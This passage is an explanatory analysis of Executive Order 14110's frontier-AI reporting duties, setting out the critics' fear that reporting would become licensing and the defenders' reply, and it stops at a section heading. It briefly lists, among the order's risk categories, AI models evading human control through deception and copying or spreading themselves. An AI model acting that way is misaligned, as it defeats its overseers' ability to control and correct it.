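# How Much Executive Order 14110 Slowed Frontier AI Developers

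## What the order required and when it applied

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence, on October 30, 2023. It set the US government's policy on AI for just under fifteen months, until President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Most of it addressed the government itself. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 actions for over 50 federal entities, on subjects including visas for AI specialists, civil rights, and the government's own use of AI.

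The dispute over whether the order slowed AI development concerns sections 4.2(a) and (b), which fill less than one of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). These sections called for reports to the federal government from frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day) and from the owners of very large computing clusters. Critics expected the reporting requirement to become a licensing requirement without any act of Congress, so that developers would need permission before acting and an authority could refuse it. Defenders saw a duty to inform that did not stop anyone from acting.

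### The legal basis

An executive order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated to him (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). Within those limits, a president can issue an order quickly. Drafts pass through the White House budget office and the Justice Department, and the Supreme Court has held that courts cannot directly review the president's own actions under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that prescribes how agencies make rules. The Act does apply to the agencies that carry out an order, which is one reason Commerce later published a draft regulation and invited comments on it.

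Orders are also easy to undo, since a later president can generally revoke them. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of a policy that George W. Bush reversed in February 2001 by revoking one of Bill Clinton's orders, and that Barack Obama reversed again in January 2009 by revoking Bush's order.

Biden based the order's reporting duties on Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which delegates to the president the power to demand information from industry. The DPA is a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets him require companies to put government contracts ahead of other work, and Title III lets him pay for new production capacity through loans, purchases and subsidies.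 Section 705 is in Title VII, which contains definitions and miscellaneous powers.

Section 705, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, broadly authorizes the president to obtain information and require reports from any person, as he finds necessary or appropriate to administer the act. Congress extended this authority in 2003 to studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Information that a company submits in confidence stays confidential unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense.

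Surveys of this kind were routine long before the order. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, lists Commerce among the departments that requested or completed assessments of industry under Title VII. Critics disputed whether the same power covered safety tests of AI models.

### Which models and which companies

The order sorted models mainly by the amount of computing that went into them. A model learns during a training run, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the training data better. Each adjustment takes a known amount of arithmetic, and the total, in single operations (FLOP), is the model's training compute. A common rule of thumb for language models is

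training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Of the six operations, two go into computing the model's output and four into working out how to correct each weight. By this rule a model with one trillion weights passes 10^26 operations, the order's main threshold, after about 17 trillion tokens.

Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can work out how much a training run will use before it starts, from the number of chips, their speed and the planned duration. Testers can't find out whether a model can help somebody build a weapon until the model exists.

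Besides setting a numerical threshold, the order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against many targets; and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so one that could explain how to make a nerve agent met the definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse.

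The reporting duty applied even before a company had built a dual-use foundation model. It covered companies developing "potential" models of this kind and those "demonstrating an intent to develop" them. The order's definitions don't cover intent, so its text leaves open whether a business plan, a large order for chips or a remark to investors would have been enough. The later draft regulation would have required companies to report activity they planned within the next six months.

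### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) set out three groups of information about models and one about hardware.

The first group covered training. Companies had to describe their ongoing and planned activities to train, develop or produce dual-use foundation models, and the physical and digital measures protecting the training process from "sophisticated threats". These measures were meant to prevent tampering, because an intruder who alters the data or code during a training run can plant a flaw that nobody notices afterwards.

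Companies also had to report who owned and who possessed the model weights, and how the holders protected them. Ownership and possession can differ, such as when a developer keeps its weights on another company's servers. The weights matter because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's consent and remove its safeguards.

The third group was the results of red-team testing, in which testers try to make a model fail or reveal dangerous abilities. Companies had to report how a model performed and what they had done about it, such as improving its results or strengthening its security. The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, which had 270 days to write it. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities,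 the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. This interim requirement covered testing "that the company has conducted", so it did not require companies to run new tests.

When the requirement took effect, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". But *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), which quoted him, also reported that companies did not yet have to meet a common standard in their tests. Section 4.2(a) set no score that a model had to reach.

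The hardware requirement applied more broadly than the others. It covered companies, individuals and other organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster, whether or not they trained models on it. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

Later parts of section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies whose foreign customers use their machines to train large models. Because the rules concerned foreign customers, they play little part in the argument about American frontier developers.

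### The thresholds

Section 4.2(b) made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for defining which models and clusters were subject to reporting, and for keeping the definition up to date. The order's interim thresholds applied until she did so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that carried out the reporting duties, proposed changing some of these thresholds in its draft regulation, published in the Federal Register (2024).

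| | Interim threshold in the order | Proposed BIS rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Clusters: speed | 10^20 operations a second, in theory | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
| Clusters: network | Over 100 gigabits a second, in one data center | Over 300 gigabits a second, no mention of a single data center |

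Sparsity lets chips skip calculations that involve zeros, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed that results. By excluding it, BIS would have kept some clusters below the threshold even though their advertised speeds exceeded it. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange updates, so the network condition distinguishes machines that can work on one model together from those that only share a building.

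A cluster exactly at the order's cluster threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, could reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs reach only part of that speed; at 40 percent, the same run would take 29 days. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, and the same cluster could reach it in under 17 minutes at maximum speed. The threshold for general models was high when Biden set it and still high in September 2024, when BIS wrote that it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

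The interim threshold covered any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, but the reporting duty extended to planned training. Read strictly, a company that had only planned a model had something to report but no model that met the threshold. The proposed BIS rule would have resolved this mismatch by applying the duty to training runs, whether under way or planned. It also defined a training run to include later stages such as fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a model that has already learned from most of its data.

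### When the duties applied

The order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports within 90 days, by January 28, 2024, so it did not bind any company on the day Biden signed it. On January 26, BIS issued a mandatory survey on the matters in section 4.2(a) to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The White House said that month that reporting had begun, and Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, takes this statement to refer to the survey.

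The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide, so BIS drafted a standing regulation. It released the draft on September 9, 2024, and published it in the Federal Register two days later, with comments due by October 11. Under the draft, a company above a threshold, or planning to cross one within six months, would have had to notify BIS by email every quarter. BIS would then have sent questions, giving the company 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-ups. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to keep confirming that for seven more quarters. BIS estimated that compliance would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year.

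The draft was wider than the order in one respect. When BIS listed what section 4.2(a)(i) required companies to report, it included a fourth item that is not in the order: other information on the safety and reliability of models or on risks to national security. BIS also reserved the right to ask about topics beyond its own list.

None of this came into force. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still described the rule as a proposal, based on a copy from November 15, 2024. BIS had issued no final version by January 20, 2025, when Trump revoked the order and thereby withdrew the instruction on which the rule rested.

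The order was in effect for 448 days, and developers were required to provide information for at most the last 360 of them. The quarterly reporting system that many of the objections were about existed only as a draft for 131 days.

### Four kinds of regulatory drag

Regulatory drag is the money and time a developer spends, and the training it forgoes, because of a rule. Boak reported that by January 2024 the large developers had already committed to safety tests in a set of categories, so the cost of running those tests was not drag, but the cost of writing them up for BIS was. Drag can take four forms, and each would leave different evidence.

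The most direct cost is compliance. It consists of the hours that lawyers, engineers and managers spend gathering the information and answering the questions, plus outside fees and secure systems for handling the material. Apart from early preparation, this cost could begin only with the survey.

Delay means that a company starts a training run or releases a finished model later than it otherwise would have. A company might hold back a release until its test results were ready for the government, even if no official had told it to wait. Comparing the actual dates with the original schedule should reveal a delay, if that schedule can be established.

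Deterrence occurs when a developer cancels a training run, shrinks it, or moves it to another country to avoid the order's requirements. It could have begun when the order was signed, or earlier if companies knew it was coming, and fear of what the rule might become could have deterred developers as much as the rule itself. Deterrence is also the hardest effect to observe, because a canceled project produces no model. One sign of it would be a cluster of models trained with just under 10^26 operations by companies that could have used more.

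The last kind is diverted staff. The people who can explain a red-team result or the protection of model weights are often the people who do the testing and build the protection. When a senior security engineer spends a week on a government questionnaire, other work may have to wait for her. Only that delayed work counts here. Her wages belong under compliance cost, to avoid counting the week twice.

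## The critics' case: reporting that would become licensing

Opposition began on the day Biden signed the order. Adam Thierer, who studies technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote on X that the order seemed to let agencies "gradually convert voluntary guidelines into a sort of back-door regulatory regime for AI". *Safety First* (Wolfe, 2023) quoted him two days later in the libertarian magazine Reason. The voluntary guidelines are separate from the reporting duty. Thierer's longer analysis, *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, published by R Street on the day of the signing, gave the example of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which companies may follow or ignore. He feared that agencies would start treating it as binding.

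Thierer warned that innovators might one day face "many layers of bureaucratic permission slips" before they could launch a product, but he did not call the order a licensing scheme. He used "licensing" for other people's proposals, which he blamed on fears taken from science fiction. Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* (2023) listed a licensing regime for the most advanced models among the things the order left out, and noted that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had embraced the idea.

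Ronald Bailey came closer to predicting a license in Reason's *Biden Issues 'A.I. Red Tape Wishlist'*. He worried that the safety tests would quickly turn into a digital version of drug approval. A company can't sell a new drug without approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which can refuse it, so he was describing full licensing. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a lobbying group for technology companies, said that under the order AI investments could already be "shut down at the whims of government bureaucrats", but he did not name a provision that gave officials this power.

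### The campaign against the order

By late January 2024, as the reporting deadline arrived, opponents in Congress and industry were trying to overturn the order or at least to "defang the industry-facing sections", a phrase quoted by Lawfare, a website on law and national security. For frontier developers, weakening those sections would have been nearly as good as overturning the order, because the reporting duties were its main requirements for them.

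As part of the campaign, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, sued for government records on why the administration had invoked the DPA. It filed the suit on January 26, the day BIS issued its survey. It had requested the records from Commerce and NIST in November and received no answer, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024). The foundation did not ask the court to block the reporting duty.

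A week later, twenty state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. All twenty were Republicans responding to NIST's request for comments on its tasks under the order, according to State AG Report's *Republican AGs Express Concern over Potential for Political Bias*. The Utah Attorney General's published list of states that joined the letter does not include California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

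The attorneys general objected that the order gave the Commerce Department a "gatekeeping function" over AI development without any authority from Congress. Fox News, which first obtained their letter, quotes them as calling the reporting requirements "merely a pretext". They suspected that the government really wanted to find out who was developing models, supervise the work, and press developers to make their models say what the administration liked. They especially feared censorship in the name of fighting disinformation. A gatekeeper normally decides who may proceed, while section 4.2(a) only had Commerce collect information. The term still fits if officials use that information to pressure developers, as the attorneys general expected.

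House Republicans took up these complaints at a subcommittee hearing on March 21, 2024 (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). Three of the four witnesses opposed the order: Thierer; Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who led AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies; and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, whom the Democrats invited, called the order preparation rather than overreach.

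Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, opened by calling the use of the DPA "quite frankly, illegal". She argued that "gatekeeping" would weaken national defense, since developers who had to share data about their most valuable assets might give up or leave the country. She went beyond the order's text when she said that companies had to share their secrets with Commerce "on a daily basis". The order said "ongoing", and BIS later proposed a quarterly schedule.

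Thierer's main complaint was that the order treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent", and in his written testimony he asked Congress for a policy that did not. He contrasted the order with the approach that Congress and the Clinton administration took to the internet in the 1990s, when companies could launch a service without asking permission and the government dealt with problems as they appeared. Huddleston also described the order as a reversal of that approach. She said that even where it was vague, it signaled to innovators that the government expected a "seek permission first approach", particularly for large models.

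Mace asked the witnesses whether Commerce had done anything yet under the DPA provisions. Chilson had heard only that some companies received a request in mid-December, which puzzled him because no existing model was thought to exceed the threshold. BIS dates its mandatory survey to January 26, eight weeks before the hearing. Chilson is a specialist, so his knowing so little about the process lends some weight to the attorneys general's description of it as "opaque". The testimony is also limited as evidence, because none of the witnesses worked for a frontier developer or described the experience of a company that had filed a report.

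Four days after the hearing, Cruz and Gramm (2024) accused the administration in the Wall Street Journal of impeding AI innovation with "aggressive regulation". Ted Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Phil Gramm is a former senator from Texas. In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. The platform did not mention licensing or the reporting duty.

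### Costs the critics expected at once

Critics often mixed claims about immediate costs with predictions that the reporting duty would grow into licensing. The record of budgets, training runs and releases during the order's 448 days can confirm or refute the claims about immediate costs. The absence of a licensing requirement in January 2025 is only weak evidence against the prediction, because Thierer had described a gradual process and Trump revoked the order after less than fifteen months.

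Chilson told the subcommittee that a developer planning its next model would have to decide whether to grow past the reporting threshold or limit itself artificially to avoid the rules. He also said that companies could move their work overseas, and that some governments were recruiting AI startups with promises of lighter regulation. Both responses would be deterrence, which leaves less evidence than any other form of regulatory drag. Chilson presented these as possibilities and named no company that had done either. Staying below the threshold would also have meant giving up a more capable model to avoid a report, which makes sense only if the report was very expensive or the developer feared what would come after it.

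Bailey expected the order to slow down safety testing itself. He acknowledged that OpenAI, Google and Meta had already been red-teaming their models, but he objected to the extra work of meeting NIST's standards and reporting the results. His claim about compliance costs and diverted staff is modest enough to be plausible. The extra work would matter most at a company where the same few people ran the tests and wrote the reports.

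The reports could also leak. Mace pointed out that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before, and asked how her department would protect the secrets of the most powerful AI systems. Mace also cited John Villasenor, a Brookings fellow, who had warned that the reports would give a foreign adversary a target list of American computing infrastructure. A successful theft could do far more damage than the paperwork, but the risk would count as regulatory drag only if a developer spent money or postponed work to guard against it.

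Several critics thought the order would hurt small companies more than large ones. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* predicted a much higher barrier for newcomers, who were left out when the administration consulted established companies. Esube Bekele, who oversaw AI investments at In-Q-Tel, a fund that invests for the US intelligence agencies, told a conference that smaller startups feared the reporting requirement. The Washington Times (2024), which reported his remarks, also quoted a Goldman Sachs analyst who said larger companies could more easily absorb the cost of complying.

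This argument fits poorly with the claim that the order held back frontier developers. If compliance costs keep rivals out of the market, the companies already in it get a benefit that offsets some of their own burden. Cruz drew this conclusion in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, accusing large technology companies of helping to bring about regulation that would harm entrepreneurs. The reporting threshold for general models was also so high that a startup had little to report. A startup had reason to worry mainly if it expected the threshold to fall, which was a prediction about future rules.

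The critics considered even a small delay serious because of foreign competition. The order did not bind developers in China or the Gulf states, and Thierer told the subcommittee that the United Arab Emirates had released an open-source model two and a half times the size of the largest American one. He also cited Europe as a warning, saying that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American and that it was hard to name a European one. Europe regulated more and ended up with fewer large companies, but the comparison does not establish how much of the gap regulation caused. Huddleston, who drew the same lesson, conceded that many other factors contributed.

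### How reporting would harden into approval

The prediction that companies would end up needing approval has five steps, which come from different critics. None of the steps requires Congress to pass a law.

The critics' case starts with a reporting duty that has no end date. *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024) argued that the DPA is a law for emergencies, yet the order imposed "ongoing" obligations and did not identify an emergency that could end. Mace told the hearing that AI was not going away, so the new powers had "no logical sunset". Unlike a single survey, a permanent duty gives officials a standing relationship with each developer, which a later administration can use for its own purposes. The quarterly notices in the proposed BIS rule support this part of the argument.

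The thresholds could also change, because the order made the Commerce Secretary responsible for updating them. A company that was exempt one year could not be sure of being exempt the next. Even a fixed threshold would cover more companies as computing became cheaper. The investor Paul Graham probably meant this when he warned, in a post that Wolfe reproduced, that the government was heading toward "regulating private individuals' computing at an exponential rate". Some people who welcomed the order also expected it to tighten. *On the Executive Order*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the hope that the government would lower the threshold and the guess that it was a precursor to stricter regulation.

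The proposed BIS rule doesn't fit this prediction well. Critics had mostly expected the government's demands to grow by covering more companies, but the rule left the main threshold unchanged. The draft did give them some support, because it widened the range of questions BIS could ask.

A federal agency would also design the tests, since red-team testing was to follow NIST's guidance. Chilson called these "government-established" tests. The order set no passing score, but an agency that writes a test also decides which dangers to test for and what counts as a bad result. A developer that has to tell the government about a bad result and its attempts to fix it may find it hard to release the model while the problem remains. Bailey's comparison with drug approval depends on this pressure. Huddleston overstated the point when she told the subcommittee that innovators had to "submit to government-run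 red teaming", because developers ran the tests themselves and the government's part was to write guidance and receive the results.

Chilson gave the most concrete account of how voluntary guidance becomes binding. The FTC can punish unfair and deceptive practices, so it may have a deception case against a company that claims to follow a standard and doesn't. The agency has also used guidance to decide what counts as unfair. After a data breach, it often compares the company's security with established best practices, and a company that fell short can face large costs and years of constraints on its business. Chilson added that courts could adopt NIST's testing standards as the standard of care in lawsuits over injuries.

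Suppose NIST recommends testing whether a model can help someone attack a power station. If a developer skips the test and a customer uses the model in such an attack, the victims' lawyers can argue that a careful company would have followed NIST's advice. The developer's lawyers will foresee this and tell it to run the test before release, so the guidance changes what the company does even though no rule requires the test.

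The data breach cases make this the best supported of the five steps. It still differs from a license, because a developer can ignore the guidance, release its model and accept the risk of a lawsuit. It also did not depend on the reporting duty. NIST had published its risk management framework before Biden signed the order, and the FTC or a court could have relied on that framework without the order. The order added more guidance, some of it written for the most powerful models.

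The last step is informal approval. A company that must disclose its plans knows officials will read them, and that the same government can investigate it, regulate it or buy its products. It may ask what officials think before it commits to a training run or a release, and change course if they seem unhappy. In his interview with The Washington Times, Thierer called this kind of implicit threat a "sword of Damocles" and said "the sword need not fall to do the damage". He was speaking of the administration's power to regulate in general and of the voluntary promises AI companies had made to the White House. The attorneys general applied the same reasoning to the reports when they wrote that the government would use them to pressure developers.

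If that happened, development would slow long before any official had the power to refuse permission, even if licensing never followed. Huddleston told the subcommittee that investors might hold back from a technology if they doubted the government would allow it to develop fully. Informal approval is very hard to detect from outside, since a company that delays a release after a phone call from an official has little reason to say so. At the hearing, Thierer said that authorities had used companies' information in the past to intimidate people without due process, but he gave no example of a frontier developer that had changed a training run or a release under such pressure.

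## The defenders' case: a duty to inform that stopped nobody

Defenders of the order judged it by section 4.2(a), which required companies to give the government information. A developer that filed its reports could train and release any model without waiting for the government to respond. They could also argue that the order required little that was new, because the leading developers had promised much of it three months earlier.

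### From promise to legal duty

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House. They had some warning that more would follow, since the White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, mentioned an executive order and bipartisan legislation. A client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), also suggested that the commitments might become a framework for later government action.

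The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the eight commitments. They overlap with section 4.2(a) on red-team testing, information sharing and the protection of model weights. Some, such as marking AI-generated images and researching bias, have no counterpart there.

The companies promised to red-team every major new model, using outside experts as well as their own staff. They promised particular attention to five kinds of risk: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; a model's use of tools and control of physical systems; its ability to copy itself; and societal harms such as bias. The interim list of testing topics in the order's official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), closely follows the first four, but it covers only biological weapons and leaves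 out societal harms. A developer that had kept its promise would therefore already have had most of the results the government wanted.

The companies' promise to share information was looser. They would "work toward" sharing what they learned about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, with each other and with governments, through a forum they would set up or join. They would also publish their safety evaluations, but could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. Those are the findings a government would most want to see, and the order gave companies a confidential way to deliver them.

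| | Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Section 4.2(a) of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team testing | Run internal and external tests for major releases | Report the results, and any steps taken in response |
| Information sharing | Work toward sharing with companies and governments | Supply specified information to the government on an ongoing basis |
| Model weights | Limit access, watch for insider threats, store unreleased weights securely | Report who owns and holds the weights, and how the holders protect them |
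| Training | No advance notice | Report current and planned training, and the security of the process |
| Computing clusters | No reports | Report existence, location and computing power |
| Consequence of refusing | None stated | Fine or prison for willful refusal |

The commitments asked for more than the order did in two respects. They called for tests, whereas the order's interim requirement covered only tests a company had already run. They also called for specific protections for unreleased weights, whereas a company with poor protections could comply with the order by describing them truthfully. The commitments covered any model more powerful overall than GPT-4 and the other models already released, so they could apply to a new model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

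The order mainly added advance notice of training and reports on computing clusters. The testing commitment applied to public releases, when a developer has already built the model and spent most of the money. With notice of planned training, officials learned about a model months earlier. The order also applied to companies that had made no such commitment.

Companies had already promised to protect their weights, so that protection, like the tests, does not count as regulatory drag. Only the reports, the training notices and the cluster filings do. Critics could answer that the commitments were never a free choice. Thierer's "sword of Damocles" remark was partly about these promises, which he thought companies had made under an implicit threat of regulation. If he was right, the government as a whole influenced developers more than the order's additions suggest. But that influence began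 before Biden signed the order, so it does not add to the drag from the order itself.

On the day of the signing, Jones (2023), in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order that looks strong*, described a change from voluntary sharing to a legal requirement. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company was grateful for the administration's leadership. The statement suggests that OpenAI did not expect the order to hold it back, though a company's public thanks to a president is weak evidence of how burdensome it expected the rules to be.

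Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments and advised the White House on AI, has since said that Biden's order added a legal duty because the administration recognized in 2023 that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough". David Sanger (2026) quoted him when Trump and the AI companies signed a new voluntary accord in September 2026. Buchanan added that advances in AI had made the need for federal action even clearer. He was defending his own work, and Sanger notes that he has consulted for Anthropic and other firms.

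His remark seems slightly at odds with the claim that the order mostly repeated what companies had promised, but the two are consistent if the order was meant to make companies keep their word. A company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor does, or when keeping it becomes expensive. A legal duty applies to all of them and adds little burden for a company that intended to keep the promise anyway.

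### What the government needed to see

Defenders also argued that the government could not sensibly decide whether to act on frontier models until it knew what companies were building. BIS made this argument at length when it published its draft rule in the Federal Register. Because the DPA concerns national defense, BIS wrote mainly about the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military and other national security programs. Manufacturers already used AI to steer aircraft and missile launchers, pick signals out of noise, and detect cyberattacks. BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve all of these products and expected foreign governments to adopt such models for their own forces.

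BIS concluded from this that it needed to know several things, including how many American companies were developing these models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so. That information would help the government decide whether it had to "stimulate development" of dual-use foundation models. Here BIS was considering how to get more frontier models, or particular types of them, and a department with that aim has little reason to slow developers down.

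BIS was also concerned about reliability. A model that behaves unpredictably inside a weapon can kill people, so BIS wanted to know how companies trained their models to respond to different inputs and how they tested them. It asked about security because an enemy who could disable or manipulate a model could disable the equipment that depended on it. It also wanted warning of dangerous capabilities that foreign adversaries or terrorists might exploit, so that the government could prepare defenses or make sure safeguards against theft were in place.

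BIS's estimate of how many companies would have to report lends the argument some support. Seven months after its first survey, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The range may be that wide because BIS was uncertain, although it may also have been avoiding any hint of what companies had told it in confidence.

The officials who announced the draft spoke in similar terms. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the reports would help the government understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems, and he presented them as a continuation of the agency's long-running industry surveys. Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary, described "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research".

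The administration sometimes claimed more for the rules than they could deliver. In the same press release, it called the information vital for "ensuring" that models met stringent standards, though neither the order nor the draft set a standard that a model had to meet. In October 2023, the White House had claimed in its fact sheet on the order, which Jon Keegan and his colleagues at The Markup reproduced with comments, that the reporting measures would ensure that systems were safe "before companies make them public". But reporting only gives officials information about a model and cannot make it safe. Claims like these made the order sound like a system of approval, which weakened the defenders' reply that critics had invented the danger.

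Buchanan made a more modest claim after leaving office, in a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times excerpted in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. He said that the administration had been "building a foundation" for a technology that would not arrive during its time in office and that the next administration would have to deal with. On this account, the reports were preparation for decisions that others would make, which also explains why Biden's officials could ask for information without saying what they would do with it.

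The argument continued after the order ended. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, whereas Biden's had required only information and records about models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the new order prohibits licensing and preclearance, and suggests that the administration wanted visibility without formal approval.

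Trump's version is voluntary, however. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of Biden's White House science office, said in an interview that the drawback is that the government has to rely on companies to show it the models they consider most risky (KIOS, *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review*, 2026). Section 4.2(b) of Biden's order dealt with part of this problem by setting a compute threshold for reporting, so the requirement did not depend on a company's opinion of its own model.

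### Why small firms had little to fear

In the order's statement of principles, Biden called for a competitive market in which "small developers and entrepreneurs can continue to drive innovation". Defenders could point to the order's thresholds as proof that he meant it, because few small companies could afford to reach them.

Federal law requires an agency to study how a new rule would affect small businesses unless it certifies that the effect will be insignificant. For this purpose, a small business has at most $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees, with lower limits in some industries. The Commerce Department's chief counsel certified that BIS's draft rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small businesses. BIS wrote that all the companies likely to exceed the rule's thresholds were "well-resourced technology companies".

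This answers the critics who expected the order to crush startups, at least for the rule as BIS drafted it. The answer is weaker for the future, because neither the order nor the draft exempted small organizations. The draft's definition of a company included universities and research centers, and its duties extended to individuals, so only the thresholds protected small organizations. BIS expected more companies to reach the thresholds as the technology advanced, but it added that later updates, evidently to raise the thresholds, might limit the increase. Graham and others had feared that more and more people would reach them.

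### What the defenders had to concede

The duty was compulsory, so defenders could not call it a continuation of the voluntary commitments in that respect. It also had no end date. BIS tried to reduce the work by asking only for changes from companies that had answered the January survey, but those companies would have had to keep reporting.

Another law firm, Covington, judged in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the requirements might not affect most AI systems, but warned that the government could extend them to more models because the agency had discretion over the technical conditions. Neil Serebryany, who ran the AI security company CalypsoAI and praised the order, told Jones that Biden had prepared the industry for further regulation by relying on the DPA.

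The administration had been open about this intention. It described the July 2023 commitments in their text as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Critics were right that Biden's officials saw reporting as an early stage of something larger. But the administration also promised in the same text to pursue bipartisan legislation alongside executive action, so the text does not support the fear that it meant to do everything without Congress.

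The defenders had no complete answer on secrecy either. The DPA protected the reports from disclosure, but it could not stop hackers from stealing them. In September 2024, six months after Mace had raised the danger of a break-in, BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it.

### The objection that the order was too weak

If the order stopped nobody, then it didn't stop developers who should have been stopped. Suppose a developer's testers found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Section 4.2(a) required the company to report the result and describe what it had done in response. If it had done nothing, it could say so in the report and still release the model.

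The report might not even have reached the government before the model's release. Under the proposed BIS rule, a company that planned a large training run for the spring would have notified BIS by April 15. If the run ended on May 10, the testers found the danger on May 20, and the company released the model on June 1, the next notice would have been due on July 15. If BIS had sent its questions that day, the company would have had until August 14 to answer, more than ten weeks after the release.

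Under the interim requirement, a careless developer could skip testing for biological weapons and have no bad result to disclose. The voluntary commitments encouraged companies to test, but carried no penalty if they didn't.

For people who wanted licensing in 2023, as Altman then did, all this left the central problem unsolved. Sanger compared AI with other industries in 2026: drug companies cannot approve their own drugs, Boeing cannot certify its own planes, and AI companies need more approvals to build a data center than to create a new model. Biden's order had not changed this. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made a related complaint about Trump's 2026 order in *The White House’s shambolic AI policy*. He welcomed testing before release but called that order's provisions "too weak", because companies could ignore them and release harmful software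 anyway. Biden's order made reporting mandatory, so only Marcus's complaint about release applies to it.

Defenders could reply that a warning is useful even when it stops nothing. Officials who learned that a model could help make a virus might strengthen screening at laboratories that sell DNA, alert hospitals, or take the evidence to Congress. Most of those measures take time, so their value would have depended on officials receiving the report before the model was public, and the draft schedule did not guarantee that.

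## Whether the government could refuse permission

A license requirement has three parts: the law forbids an activity without permission, an official can refuse that permission, and anyone who goes ahead without it faces a penalty. For example, a restaurant must apply before it serves wine, the licensing board can turn it down, and selling wine without a license is an offense. If the restaurant only had to notify the city, it could serve wine without waiting for approval.

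### Section 4.2 against the test

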